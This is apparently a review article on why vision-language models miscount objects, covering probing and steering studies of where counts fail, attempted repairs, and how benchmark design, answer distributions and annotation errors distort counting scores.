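The rule raised accuracy by 12 to 22 points, so the models could often count the right things once the prompt specified them. General instructions, or rules meant for a different kind of decoy, produced at most a fifth of that gain, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

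Comparing the kinds of decoy also helps locate the step that fails. Rules helped most with lookalikes, duplicates such as reflections, wrong units, printed numbers and expected numbers, where the model has to determine what belongs in the count or ignore a competing number. They helped much less when the model had to count a repeated structure or a set so large that it tended to estimate.

The researchers tried to avoid ambiguity in the neutral questions, because a model could otherwise be marked wrong for choosing a different but reasonable reading. Independent reviewers counted the objects without seeing the recorded answer, and the researchers removed questions that remained ambiguous. Wording clearly matters, since changing "are there" to "are visible" changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by 6.7 points. The researchers also wrote versions that implied the rule through a realistic situation,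 such as counting apples to bake a pie, where a reflected apple wouldn't count. These versions didn't improve overall performance, although their scores aren't directly comparable because they needed an extra step of reasoning.

Reasoning helped the models more when the question gave them the rule than when they had to find it themselves. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.8's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 48.0% on questions that gave the rule and from 12.7% to 27.2% on neutral questions.

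The low scores don't represent counting in general, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept an image only if three other models had all answered the neutral question wrongly and at least one had given a decoy answer. This selection favours errors of interpretation, which probably make up a smaller share of errors in ordinary use. Even with the rule, GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 35% of the images. About half of those wrong answers matched a decoy, so in those cases the model either didn't follow the rule or couldn't apply it to the picture.

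## Where does the count go wrong inside a current model, and what corrects it?

To answer "How many dots are there?" correctly, a vision-language model has to pick out the dots, represent how many there are, and name the number. If an image shows seven dots and the model answers "5", it may have merged two pairs of neighbouring dots, registered all seven but never combined them into a total, or formed the right total and then written the wrong number.

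The answer alone can't separate these explanations, so researchers look inside the model. They can train probes on its internal activations to find what information is available at a given point. One probe might locate the dots, which tests whether the model has picked them out, while another tries to read "7" from a single vector, which tests whether the model has formed a total. If the second probe is right but the model's answer is wrong, the error probably occurs when the model names the number.

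Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting the answer, so researchers also hide or alter some of them and check whether the answer changes as expected.

### Go boards with more than 49 stones

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang and colleagues built a model small enough that they could control everything it learned, with a two-layer visual encoder feeding a two-layer language network. They first trained the language network to count a target character in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 targets. They then continued this text training while also training the whole model to count black stones in images of a Go board, which has 361 points. No training image showed more than 49 black stones. Each board also held white stones, so the model couldn't count by judging how full the board was.

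The model counted characters perfectly up to 99, but when it counted stones in images, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% at 50 stones. It wrote numbers digit by digit and could write "75" after reading 75 characters, so the problem wasn't an inability to write larger numbers. Its wrong answers clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, and sometimes it gave no answer.

To test whether the model had picked out the stones, the researchers trained a probe $f$ to decide whether a single image vector $z_i$ came from a point with a black stone. They then added up its decisions over all 361 points:

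$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i)$$

The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, but this sum matched the true count on boards with up to 120.

This result is narrower than it may appear. Whether one point holds a black stone doesn't depend on how many other stones there are, so a detector that works with 49 stones on the board should also work with 120. The researchers also added up the detected stones themselves. The probe therefore shows that the model has the information needed for a count, but not that it holds a total.

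Pang and colleagues also found 100% probe accuracy in every layer of the language network on boards with 50 to 99 stones, and concluded that the exact number is encoded there. But a probe with a separate output for each number could not produce "75" after training only on numbers up to 49. So these probes presumably detect single stones too, and if so, they have the same limitation.

Another test gives better evidence that the model represents a total. The researchers retrained it to judge whether a board and a string of characters showed equal quantities, again with no more than 49 stones in training. Accuracy stayed above 70% for much of the range from 50 to 99, where guessing would score 50%, and fell to chance above 99. So the model had some representation of quantities it couldn't name. That representation may be only approximate, since a rough estimate is enough to reject pairs that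 differ greatly.

The researchers also checked whether the model's answers depended on the vectors their probe had identified. On boards with up to 49 stones, they hid the vectors of one to five black stones from the attention layers. If the model counts from those vectors, hiding three of them should lower its answer by three. The answer almost always fell by the number of vectors hidden when they hid up to three, and in about three-quarters of cases when they hid five.

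### Two separate kinds of number?

From these tests, Pang and colleagues concluded that the model fails at naming the quantity. They proposed that it learns one representation of quantity for images and another for text, and that the two are linked only where training linked them. They call this the fractured magnitude hypothesis.

As further support, they looked for the attention heads that the model needed for each task. The heads needed to count stones didn't overlap with those needed to count characters in 73.58% of cases. But according to the paper's appendix, the language network has only four heads. If each task needed one head, picked at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence for two separate systems.

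They also concluded that more data alone won't solve the problem, but their experiment showed only that practice with text didn't extend the range over which the model could count in images. The model counted perfectly wherever it had trained on images, and the results give no evidence that adding images of 50 to 99 stones would have failed.

### The same test on Qwen3-VL-32B

The researchers then tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-size open model, on boards of six by six points with up to 20 black stones. They sized each stone to match one image vector and asked the model to reason step by step. Its accuracy at counting stones dropped sharply above five and was close to zero by 15, while its accuracy at counting characters stayed above 50%.

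Summing the outputs of a probe for single stones, as before, gave counts that were off by less than 0.1 on average. The probe was more than 99% accurate at the end of the visual encoder and through the first 40 layers of the language model, and its accuracy declined mildly over the last 20 or so. The counting errors on these boards therefore did not come from a failure to pick out the stones.

It is less clear whether Qwen3-VL failed to form a total or failed to name it. The evidence comes from stone-by-stone probes and the pattern of its errors, not from the comparison and masking tests. The model often missed by exactly one when counting characters, but its answers varied widely around the true number when counting stones. Pang and colleagues interpret that spread as estimating the number of objects in an image instead of counting them, but a model with only a rough total would produce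 the same spread even if it named numbers perfectly.

Qwen3-VL has almost certainly trained on images of six to twenty things together with the right number, so, unlike the small model, it isn't dealing with numbers beyond its training range. The researchers chose it because other open models couldn't reliably count stones even when there were fewer than ten, so the conclusion about large models is based on this one model.

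### Reading a total from a single vector

A probe that predicts the number from one vector can show that a model has a total, which adding up a probe's decisions can't do. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) used the vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. They studied two sizes of InternVL2 and two of Qwen3-VL, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on synthetic images of one to nine shapes. For each model, they trained separate probes to predict the true count, the count the model would state, and whether the model's answer would be wrong.

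Most types of probe predicted the true count with an F1 score above 80% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms), and on Qwen3-VL-8B they were nearly perfect. The true count became readable in earlier layers than the stated count, which was clearest in the layers near the end. For small numbers, then, these models gather something close to a total in one place before they answer.

The researchers next asked whether the true count and the stated count use the same directions in the model's activations. They took the $k$ main directions that each probe relied on, matched them into the closest pairs, and averaged the cosines $\rho_i$ of the angles between them:

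$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i$$

Identical directions score 1, a single pair 60 degrees apart scores 0.5, and perpendicular directions score 0. Alignment was close to zero for two of the four probe types and higher but still limited for the other two. El-Shangiti and colleagues concluded that the right count is present but only weakly connected to the answer.

A low alignment score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even two probes trained on the same labels might learn different directions if they start from different random points. On one set of images, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 92% of the time, so the true and stated counts were nearly identical, and the probes trained on them should have been closely aligned. If they were not, the score reflects something other than a gap between stored and stated counts.

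### Steering towards the right answer

To find out whether the probe's directions affect the answer, the same researchers changed the activations of InternVL2-1B. Let $x$ be the vector at the chosen layer, $w_y$ the probe's weights for the true count and $w_{\hat{y}}$ its weights for the count the model had stated. The altered vector is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\text{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert}$$

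where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\text{RMS}(x)$ is the typical size of the entries in $x$. If the model says 4 and the answer is 6, this pushes the vector away from "4" and towards "6".

Pushing in the probe's direction raised accuracy on images with mixed colours and shapes from about 27% to nearly 46% at the best strength. On two other sets, accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points. Pushing in a random direction didn't help, and lowered accuracy when the push was strong, so the probe's direction influences the answer.

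The method needs the right answer in advance, so it can't serve as a repair. It also doesn't prove that the model had the right count to begin with, because a push towards "6" could make the model write "6" even if its own activations didn't already favour six. Even with this help, the model was wrong on more than half of the images with mixed colours and shapes.

### Errors at the output layer

Alghisi and colleagues traced the fault to the output layer. They placed one to nine simple shapes on a black nine-by-nine grid and trained linear probes on successive layers of five open models. After the last language layer, a probe on the vector at the final position was nearly perfect. LLaVA-OneVision's output layer, given the same vector, was about 30 points less accurate.

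An output layer scores each word or digit in the vocabulary by multiplying this vector by the weights for that word or digit, and it favours the one with the highest score. A linear probe works in much the same way. So a rule of the kind the output layer uses could separate the nine numbers, but the model's own weights separated them badly.

Alghisi and colleagues tested this by retraining only the output layer, using ten kinds of object that didn't appear in the test. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 81.1%, which supports their explanation for part of the errors but is still well below the near-perfect probe. The probe's task was easier, because it was trained and tested on the same 24 combinations of shape and colour, with layouts that repeated across all of them. The retrained models also kept some of their old strengths and weaknesses with particular numbers, so the researchers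 suspected a cause deeper in the model.

Weakness with particular numbers is a sign of trouble with naming the number. In *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, Le Dinh Anh, Irawan and Vo (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 99.3% of images with two shapes, 0% with eleven and 20.1% with twelve. Crowding alone should make twelve shapes harder to count than eleven. LLaVA-1.5-7B never got 7, 8, 9 or 11 right. *GeoScope* (2026), a paper on satellite images, cites earlier work in which models favoured round numbers such as 5 and 10.

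The language model also makes a large difference. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on images of 1 to 100 objects, with twelve possible answers. InternVL3-8B scored 77.2% and InternVL3-1B scored 15.6%. Both use an encoder from the same family, but their language models have about 7 billion and half a billion parameters, respectively.

Fu and colleagues examined the language models separately by giving each one the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 100 and comparing the resulting vectors. In the four models that counted well, the numbers fell almost in order along the main direction of variation, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.64 in the three that counted badly. Poor ordering would make it harder to match a quantity to its name, though better language models may also count better for other reasons.

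### Does the visual encoder lose objects?

Probing studies have mostly found that visual encoders retain the count. Alghisi and colleagues concluded that the average of the encoder's vectors contained enough information to solve their task. Fu and colleagues could read the number early in the encoder in both strong and weak models. It stayed readable through the language layers in the strong models but became less readable towards the output in the weak ones.

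Averaging does some of the counting, however. Suppose *n* identical shapes lie on a grid of 81 cells, and that every filled cell produces the vector $v_1$ and every empty one $v_0$. The average is

$$\bar{v} = v_0 + \frac{n}{81}(v_1 - v_0)$$

Each extra shape moves the average by the same amount, so a probe can learn to read *n* from it even if the model never forms a total. Fu and colleagues trained their probes on dots that were all the same size, so the probes could also have relied on the total area, which grew with the count. The models themselves didn't need that cue to answer correctly. When the researchers kept the total area constant, accuracy rose by about 1 point in the four strong models and by 12 points in the three weak ones.

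These probes also used clean images of separate shapes, which are the easiest to pick out. Evidence that the encoder loses objects comes from harder images, and most of it is based on the models' answers, not their activations.

Le Dinh Anh and colleagues tested ten open models on images of up to twelve shapes. An encoder cuts each image into patches, and the researchers controlled where the shapes sat relative to those patches. They expected a small shape to be easiest to detect inside one patch and hardest at a corner where four patches meet. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy.

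| Arrangement of the shapes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Small, each centred in one patch | 39.1 |
| Small, each on a vertical border between patches | 43.4 |
| Small, each on a horizontal border between patches | 42.1 |
| Small, each where four patches meet | 45.5 |
| Larger, 2.5 to 4 patches wide | 49.4–53.7 |
| Packed closely together or touching | 10.9–28.2 |

Splitting a shape across patches did not make counting worse. Eight of the ten models counted better when shapes sat on patch corners than when they sat inside a patch. Counting improved with larger shapes and got much worse when shapes were packed closely. The encoder may well represent two touching shapes as one, but we can't prove from the models' answers alone that the error began in the encoder.

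Closeness alone doesn't cause the miscounts. Alghisi and colleagues compared clustered and scattered shapes, keeping each shape in its own cell, and five of their seven models did better on the clusters. PaliGemma 2 was a clear exception, scoring 59.8% on clusters and 77.6% on scattered shapes.

Texture also affects counting. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta and colleagues kept the number and position of the objects fixed and changed only their appearance. The average error of four models was between 7% and 10% of the true count with plain green objects, and between 36% and 80% with cross-hatched ones. The models had to name the same numbers in both cases, so the difference must start earlier, when the model decides what is an object or whether it matches the question. The question mentioned the objects' colour, which the hatching may have made harder to recognise.

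Sengupta and colleagues attribute counting errors mainly to weak visual grounding, where the model connects words poorly to the right parts of the image. Their main evidence is that versions of the models trained to reason didn't count consistently better. On fewer than ten objects with coloured backgrounds, Kimi-VL's reasoning version had an average error of 13.5%, against 2.0% for the ordinary version. Qwen's reasoning version did well on such small sets but often got stuck in endless reasoning on larger ones. These results rule out a simple lack of reasoning steps as the cause, but they don't show that the fault is in the encoder, which the researchers didn't probe for counts.

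Distractors lowered accuracy more when they resembled the target. When Alghisi and colleagues asked for the number of magenta circles, adding small red stars lowered average accuracy by 14 points, and adding large red circles lowered it by 23. Their encoder probes used images without such distractors, so they don't show whether the encoder separates red circles from magenta ones well enough.

### Do objects fade in the language layers?

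Le Dinh Anh and colleagues also looked for the objects inside the models, by attaching the same small object detector to the visual encoder, the network that connects it to the language model, and the language model itself. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably a detector finds objects and places boxes around them correctly. In Qwen2.5-VL, average precision fell from 0.554 in the connecting network to 0.282 in the language model, and in Qwen3-VL it fell from 0.705 to 0.372.

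This may be compatible with the stone probes, which stayed above 99% accurate through 40 language layers of Qwen3-VL-32B, because deciding whether a known patch holds a stone is much easier than drawing an accurate box around an object. A model could lose the exact outline of each object while keeping the information that something is there.

A loss of position information doesn't have to cause a counting error either, because once a model has a total, it no longer needs to store where each object was. The loss would matter if it happened before the model had finished counting, or if it were worse in images the model got wrong, but average precision over all images can't show whether either is true.

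The same researchers found that the language layers gave only about 10.7% of their attention to the image and the rest to text, which they see as a sign that the models underuse the image. The share alone doesn't establish that, because a model might need only a little attention to the image if that attention goes to the right parts. Raising the share and checking whether counting improves would test their interpretation.

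### How much do repairs help?

Researchers have tried to correct each of these steps. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) tries to help the model pick out objects by adding visual structure to the input and using a prompt written for counting. The table compares this method with four others. Each percentage is the share of exact answers, and the tests differ too much in difficulty to rank the methods by their gains.

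| Repair | Step it targets | Model and test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the output layer (Alghisi and colleagues) | Naming | Five models, simple shapes | 61.0 | 78.1 |
| Retrain the output layer | Naming | Five models, photographs | 57.8 | 62.2 |
| Train on photographs (Le Dinh Anh and colleagues) | All | Qwen3-VL, photographs | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| Train on photographs | All | Qwen3-VL, circles | 48.1 | 18.2 |
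| Strengthen attention to objects (Sengupta and colleagues) | Picking out, forming a total | Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Strengthen attention to objects | Picking out, forming a total | Kimi-VL, photographs | 16.0 | 14.3 |
| Ask again after a predicted error (El-Shangiti and colleagues) | Any | InternVL2-4B, mixed shapes | 34.6 | 50.2 |
| Ask again after a predicted error | Any | Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9 | 88.6 |
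| Add structure and a prompt (*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*) | Picking out | Qwen2.5-VL, 10–20 objects | 5.8 | 40.8 |
| Add structure and a prompt | Picking out | Claude Sonnet, 10–20 objects | 8.5 | 10.7 |

Training only the output layer takes modest hardware. Alghisi and colleagues did it on a single graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. For photographs, they retrained the layer on 3,000 images from PixMo-Count, balanced by count and type of object. The gain on photographs was about a quarter of the gain on simple shapes, as one would expect if photographs cause more errors before the naming step.

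Broader training can make a model worse at some tasks it could already do. When Le Dinh Anh and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on photographs from FSC-147, its accuracy on other photographs from that set more than doubled, but its accuracy on images of circles fell by 30 points. Two other models improved on both kinds of image.

**Changing attention.** Those researchers also tried training models to look at the image more. They added a penalty to the loss whenever the share of attention on the image, *s*, fell below 40%:

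$$L = \max(0,\; 0.4 - s)$$

Adding the penalty to the training changed accuracy on the FSC-147 test photographs by −0.5, −0.6 and +0.5 points in three models. More attention to the image didn't help by itself, which weakens the idea that a low share of attention causes the errors.

Sengupta and colleagues changed attention without any training, and increasing it across the whole image often lowered accuracy. Doubling the weight on every part of the image in every layer cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on synthetic images from 33% to 7%. Forcing nearly all attention onto the image reduced accuracy to zero. The most consistent method changed attention in the later layers, strengthening it on the objects and weakening it elsewhere in the image. This method produced the small gain for Qwen3-VL-8B shown in the table, but a small loss for Kimi-VL.

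That method needs a separate model to outline the objects first. A model that can outline them accurately has already done the hardest part of the count, so the method is more useful for studying errors than for preventing them.

**Asking again.** El-Shangiti and colleagues used their error probes to decide when a model should reconsider. If a probe predicted a mistake, they repeated the model's answer in a second prompt, told the model that the answer was definitely wrong and asked for the correct count. Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of model and image set, by an average of 5.3 points on synthetic images and 6.4 on CountBench.

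The largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, didn't depend on the probe. Asking again about every image scored 50.9%, compared with 50.2% when the probe was used. Asking about every image did at least as well as using the probe in eight of the 20 combinations. The probe was most useful with the weakest model, InternVL2-1B, which often changed correct answers when every answer was challenged.

A second attempt can also succeed by luck. With counts from one to nine, ruling out one wrong answer leaves eight possibilities, so a random guess is right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17% of the mistakes that the probe detected, about the same as guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 25% and 61%, so it probably had useful information that its first answer did not reflect.

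The probes may have learned which images are difficult instead of detecting mistakes. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspected this of the error probes they trained on the visual encoder, because images with more objects look different and also produce more errors. Training a probe also requires labelled images and access to the model's activations, which users of closed models don't have.

**Dividing the image.** If a model can name small numbers reliably, another option is to split a large count into smaller ones and add up the answers, as Qharabagh and colleagues (2026) do in *LVLM-Count*. A simple cut can run through an object, which is then counted twice, so their method includes a step that keeps objects whole. They report that the method works across several datasets.

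Dividing an image into pieces doesn't remove every error. If an image of 40 objects is split into eight pieces with five objects each, and a model counts each piece correctly 95% of the time, it gets all eight right only 66% of the time. But most of the remaining errors would be small, so a model that fails completely at counting 40 objects at once could still come close. The model also has to process eight images instead of one.

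A separate object detector can give the language model a list of the objects in the image along with the question. The model then selects the relevant entries and counts them as text, which Qwen3-VL-32B did better than counting stones in an image. However, the detector's mistakes can carry over into the answer, as when the specialised counters included squares from a checkerboard background.

**Pointing to each object.** A model can also make the list itself, by marking or naming each object before it gives a number. As with a detector's list, the model then counts text instead of the image, and it doesn't need to hold a large total in one vector. It still misses any object it fails to pick out, which may be why numbered tags helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with plain discs but not with crowded photographs.

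Prompts alone may not be enough to improve counting. *GeoScope* concludes from several earlier studies that listing, pointing and reasoning don't consistently help without training. Jia and colleagues cite two recent projects that train models on examples of pointing, so the models practise placing the marks as well as counting them.

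## What can a score on number questions establish?

Researchers compare systems and fixes by their scores on number questions. These scores depend on how well a system counts, but also on what else the test asks, how often each number is the right answer, and how reliable the answer key is.

### Number questions that don't ask for a count

Trott and colleagues built HowMany-QA by filtering VQA v2, because they wanted to train and test their systems only on questions that require counting. A question had to contain "how many", "number of", "amount of" or "count of", and its answer had to be a whole number from 0 to 20. They rejected any question containing "number of the", which often refers to a printed number, such as the number of a bus.

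The filter removed questions about the time on a clock (9:35), a man's age (60), a batter's number (59) and how many people a jet seats (200). Answering these takes reading, judging age or estimating from general knowledge. VQA's standard results combine these questions with the counting questions in a single score.

Of the 57,606 training questions in VQA v2 with number answers, 47,542 (83%) passed the filter. The other 17% can still distort the score. Zhang and colleagues' soft-attention system scored 51.69% on "how many" questions but 44.83% on all number questions. If about 83% of number questions ask "how many", the system scored only about 11% on the rest. A later system that answered 90% of those other questions correctly, because it could read clocks and the numbers on shirts, would gain about 13 points on number questions without counting any better.

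The filter selects questions by their wording, so it makes some mistakes. It would include "How many people does this car seat?" if the answer were 5, although that isn't a count of anything in the picture. It would exclude a question about 25 birds on a wire because the answer is above 20.

### How the spread of counts sets the score

Even when every question asks for a count, the average score can mislead. Suppose a system counts perfectly up to 4 and answers "5" whenever there are more. The table shows its results on two tests of 100 questions each. The first test has mostly small counts, and the second has five questions for every count from 1 to 20.

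| True count | Questions, first test | Correct | Questions, second test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| More than 5 | 7 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 93 | 100 | 25 |

The same system scores 93% on one test and 25% on the other. If a share $w_c$ of the questions has the true count $c$, and the system's accuracy on those questions is $a_c$, then

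$$\text{score} = \sum_c w_c\, a_c$$

The accuracies $a_c$ depend on the system, but the shares $w_c$ depend only on the test. On the first test, a system that could count any number of objects would score just 7 points more than this one.

Real tests tend to resemble the first. *Quantity Matters* (2024) reports that about 68% of the counting questions a program can make directly from COCO's object labels have the answer 1. It reduced this imbalance by keeping at most 50 questions for any combination of object and count. *CountVideoBench* reports that in nine video benchmarks that include counting questions, the three most common counts make up 45% to 93% of the answers, and the median count is never above five.

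Ordinary questions also rarely have zero as the answer, since people seldom ask about things a photograph doesn't show. To add such questions, Acharya and colleagues identified objects missing from a photograph and reused counting questions about those objects from elsewhere in their dataset.

### Giving rare numbers equal weight

Researchers can also correct the imbalance when they calculate the score. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) introduced TDIUC (the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge), which has about 1.65 million questions of 12 types. About 40% ask whether an object is present and only 10% ask for a count, so Kafle and Kanan scored each type separately and averaged the 12 results, as they had recommended in their earlier survey.

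Giving each question type equal weight changed which system scored higher. Over all questions together, a plain four-layer network scored 81.07% and a version of MCB without attention scored 79.20%. With equal weights, the MCB version scored 65.75% and the plain network 60.87%.

The answers to counting questions have the same imbalance. In TDIUC, more than 35% of them are "two", and "one" is nearly as common. Kafle and Kanan therefore also calculated accuracy for each of the 16 possible numbers and averaged those figures, which amounts to setting every $w_c$ to 1/16.

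| System | All counting questions (%) | Average over the 16 numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "two" | 36.19 | 6.25 |
| Question only | 44.51 | 10.30 |
| Four-layer network | 51.12 | 16.43 |
| MCB with attention | 51.01 | 20.80 |
| Neural module network | 49.21 | 15.52 |
| RAU | 48.43 | 23.11 |

RAU, a network that works through each question in several steps, had the lowest ordinary score of the four systems in this table that used the image, but the highest average over the numbers. The four-layer network had the highest ordinary score mainly because it did well on the common numbers.

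Another experiment suggests that some errors on rare numbers come from a bias toward common answers. Kafle and Kanan tested MCB only on questions with rare answers. It got 4.87% of the counting questions right after training on all of TDIUC, and 29.83% after training only on questions with rare answers. The second version's accuracy, averaged over the rare numbers, was 18.96%. That version had fewer numbers to choose from, which made guessing easier, so not all of the gain reflects better counting.

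Equal weighting makes the average less reliable when a number has few questions. If only ten questions had the answer 15, each would change the average over 16 numbers by about 0.6 points, so a few lucky guesses could affect the result.

### Errors in the answer key

The answer key may be wrong, especially for large counts. For *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), two people counted the objects in each of 1,520 AI-generated pictures. Their counts matched for 74% of the pictures whose prompts asked for 2 to 8 objects, but for only 52% of those whose prompts asked for 12 to 30.

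Suppose both people are equally likely to be right, make mistakes independently and never make the same mistake. The chance that they agree is then the square of the chance that one of them is right. Since $\sqrt{0.52} \approx 0.72$, a perfect counter would score about 72% against one person's answers on the larger sets, compared with 86% on the smaller ones. In that study, a third person settled each disagreement. Without such a check, a system's accuracy can appear to fall on large counts even if its counting doesn't get worse.

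Annotators sometimes disagree about what to count. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found little disagreement overall, but two annotators counted half a coconut as a whole one, while three followed the instructions and counted it as a half. Some annotators also thought of fried eggs as a dish rather than eggs.

One remedy is to keep only questions on which people agree. Kafle and Kanan, and later Acharya and colleagues, took counting questions from VQA only if at least five of the ten annotators gave the same answer. This removes unclear questions, but probably also many large counts, because people disagree about those more often. Kafle and Kanan also generated counting questions from COCO's labels, but only for objects that covered at least 2,000 pixels (the area of a square about 45 pixels wide), which makes the answer key more reliable but also makes the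 test easier.

For *CountQA* (2025), the researchers took every photograph themselves and counted the objects on the spot, where they could walk around to check for hidden objects and recount if unsure. They then counted the objects in the photograph to make sure it showed the same number.

COCO-QA has a different problem, because its answers come from captions. Suppose a caption mentions two sheep by a fence, but the photograph shows three more in the distance. The answer key lists "two", so a system that counts all five sheep gets no credit.

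Turning captions into questions also produced some confusing wording. One question is "How many different types of carrying cases in various colors?", and the answer key lists "four". A person could reasonably count the cases, the types or the colours. Another is about how many leftover donuts a red bicycle is holding.

Overlap between the training and test sets can make a score too high. In COCO-QA, 23.29% of the test questions also appear in training, and 18.70% appear there with the same answer. A model could therefore solve as many as 80% of the repeated questions by looking up the old answer.

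Ren and colleagues did not report overlap separately for number questions, but copying training answers seems to have helped little on them. They tested a system that finds the training examples most similar to a new question and image and uses their answers. It scored 44.96% on all questions and 36.99% on number questions, less than one percentage point above always answering "two".

### Models that favour certain numbers

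An average can also hide a model's preference for particular answers. *CountVideoBench* tests for such preferences with 2,600 short computer-generated videos, 100 for each of 26 counts between 5 and 50. Many of the counts are consecutive, such as 18 to 22. Each video shows motionless cubes or spheres of one colour while the camera turns, and the model receives ten frames.

If models failed only because large sets are harder, their accuracy should fall fairly steadily as the count rises. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly followed this pattern, answering correctly on 95% and 93% of videos with five objects but on fewer than 20% for most of the larger counts.

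The open model LLaVA-Video-7B did not. It was right on 95% of videos with 20 objects and 94% of those with 50, but on none of those with 40, because it never answered "40". It answered "20" for 716 videos, although only 100 videos showed 20 objects, so that answer was right 13% of the time. Its high accuracy at 20 was the same kind of coincidence as the perfect score on fives in the earlier example, where the system answered "5" for every count above four.

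When a model favors certain numbers, its score can depend heavily on which counts appear in the test images. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 26.8% across all 26 counts in the benchmark, but it would have scored 56% if the benchmark had included only 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 objects.

However, the model usually gave whichever of its most common answers was closest to the true count, and 56.3% of its answers were within 10% of that count, so it wasn't choosing at random. It seems to estimate roughly how many objects there are and then choose from a short list.

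GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used a much wider range of answers, but still favoured some. GPT-5.4 answered "39" for 126 more videos than any other number from 37 to 41, and answered "30" unusually rarely.

The preferences don't seem to come from the wording of the question. Across three wordings, LLaVA-Video-7B's overall score varied from 18.7% to 26.8%, but it always scored zero on videos with 40 objects. It also scored zero on those videos for both shapes and all five colours.

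Unclear videos can't explain the models' errors either. Twenty people watched the same ten frames from 104 of the videos, with no time limit, and averaged 90.8% accuracy. Their accuracy fell gradually from about 99% for the smallest counts to 74% for 50 objects, but their most common answer was correct for every video.

The task is harder than counting in a single picture, though. In 83% of the videos, at least one object leaves the view, so a model has to combine several frames without counting anything twice.

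### What people expect

Users may expect a system to count much better than it does. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked 88 people to predict whether HieCoAtt, a 2016 attention system, would answer questions correctly. They saw the image and question but not the system's answer, and knew only that the system was an AI trained to answer questions about images.

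Across 1,000 question-image pairs, people expected the system to be right 75.46% of the time, but it was right 61.52% of the time. They also expected it to answer number questions correctly quite often, although it scored only about 35% on VQA's number questions in another experiment. Perhaps they assumed that a task they find easy would also be easy for the system.

In a second experiment, some participants learned after each of 50 predictions whether the system had been right. On 50 further images, their predictions were about 13 points more accurate than those of people who got no feedback. The size of the gain is uncertain because only two people took part for each question and condition. Showing participants the system's confidence or its attention weights did not improve their predictions further.

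### What a report on counting should include

Before reporting a score, researchers should remove questions that don't ask for a count and explain how they established the right answers. They should then break down the results in several ways, each of which prevents a different false conclusion.

Researchers should report results separately for each true count, so that readers don't conclude that a system can count in general when it can count only small sets. Each count needs enough images, because at 50% accuracy the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 images and 19 with seven. Researchers should also publish how often the system gave each answer, so that readers can see whether it favours a particular number.

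The size of the errors shows whether wrong answers are near misses or useless, which exact accuracy can't show. The table gives some results from *CountVideoBench*.

| Model | Exact (%) | Within 10% (%) | RMSE | Videos answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.6 | 55.3 | 5.2 | 97.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 26.8 | 56.3 | 6.1 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| NVILA-15B | 12.5 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 100.0 |
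| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Exact accuracy alone can mislead, since GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro but made much smaller errors. RMSE alone can mislead too. LLaVA-Video-7B and NVILA-15B have the same RMSE, although one gave twice as many exact answers. VideoLLaMA2-7B has the lowest RMSE only because it gave a number for very few videos, so researchers also need to report the share of questions that a model answered.

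A blind baseline helps avoid concluding that a system counted objects when it only learned which answers are common. Always answering "1" scores 33.8% on HowMany-QA, so a score of 40% there would be weak evidence of counting. On CountVideoBench, always guessing the same one of its 26 counts scores 3.8%, so a score of 27.6% is much stronger evidence that a model gets some information about quantity from the images. If the training data resembles the test, the blind baseline should be trained on it too, or it will underestimate how well guessing can score.

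Tests on held-out object types can show whether a system that counts the objects in its training questions can also count others. Trott and colleagues divided their questions into five groups by how common the counted object was in training, and added a sixth for objects that never appeared there. All three of their systems did better on common objects. IRLC, which picks out objects one at a time, stayed ahead of the soft-attention system in all six groups, so its advantage didn't depend on familiar objects.

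When a model's training data is secret, researchers can at least report its results by object type. GPT-5.4 answered correctly on 34% of CountVideoBench's videos of cubes but only 17% of its videos of spheres, although both shapes are familiar.

Finally, researchers should score simple counting questions separately from compositional ones, which add a condition. Most counting questions in VQA v2 are simple, so the compositional ones have little effect on the average score. Readers who see only that average may conclude that a system can apply conditions when it mostly counts whatever the question names.

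Suppose 80% of a test's questions are simple and the rest are compositional. A system that gets 90% of the simple questions and 30% of the compositional ones right scores 78% overall, while a system that gets 75% of both right scores 75%. The first has the higher average, but the second is more likely to be right about how many of the bottles on a shelf are empty.
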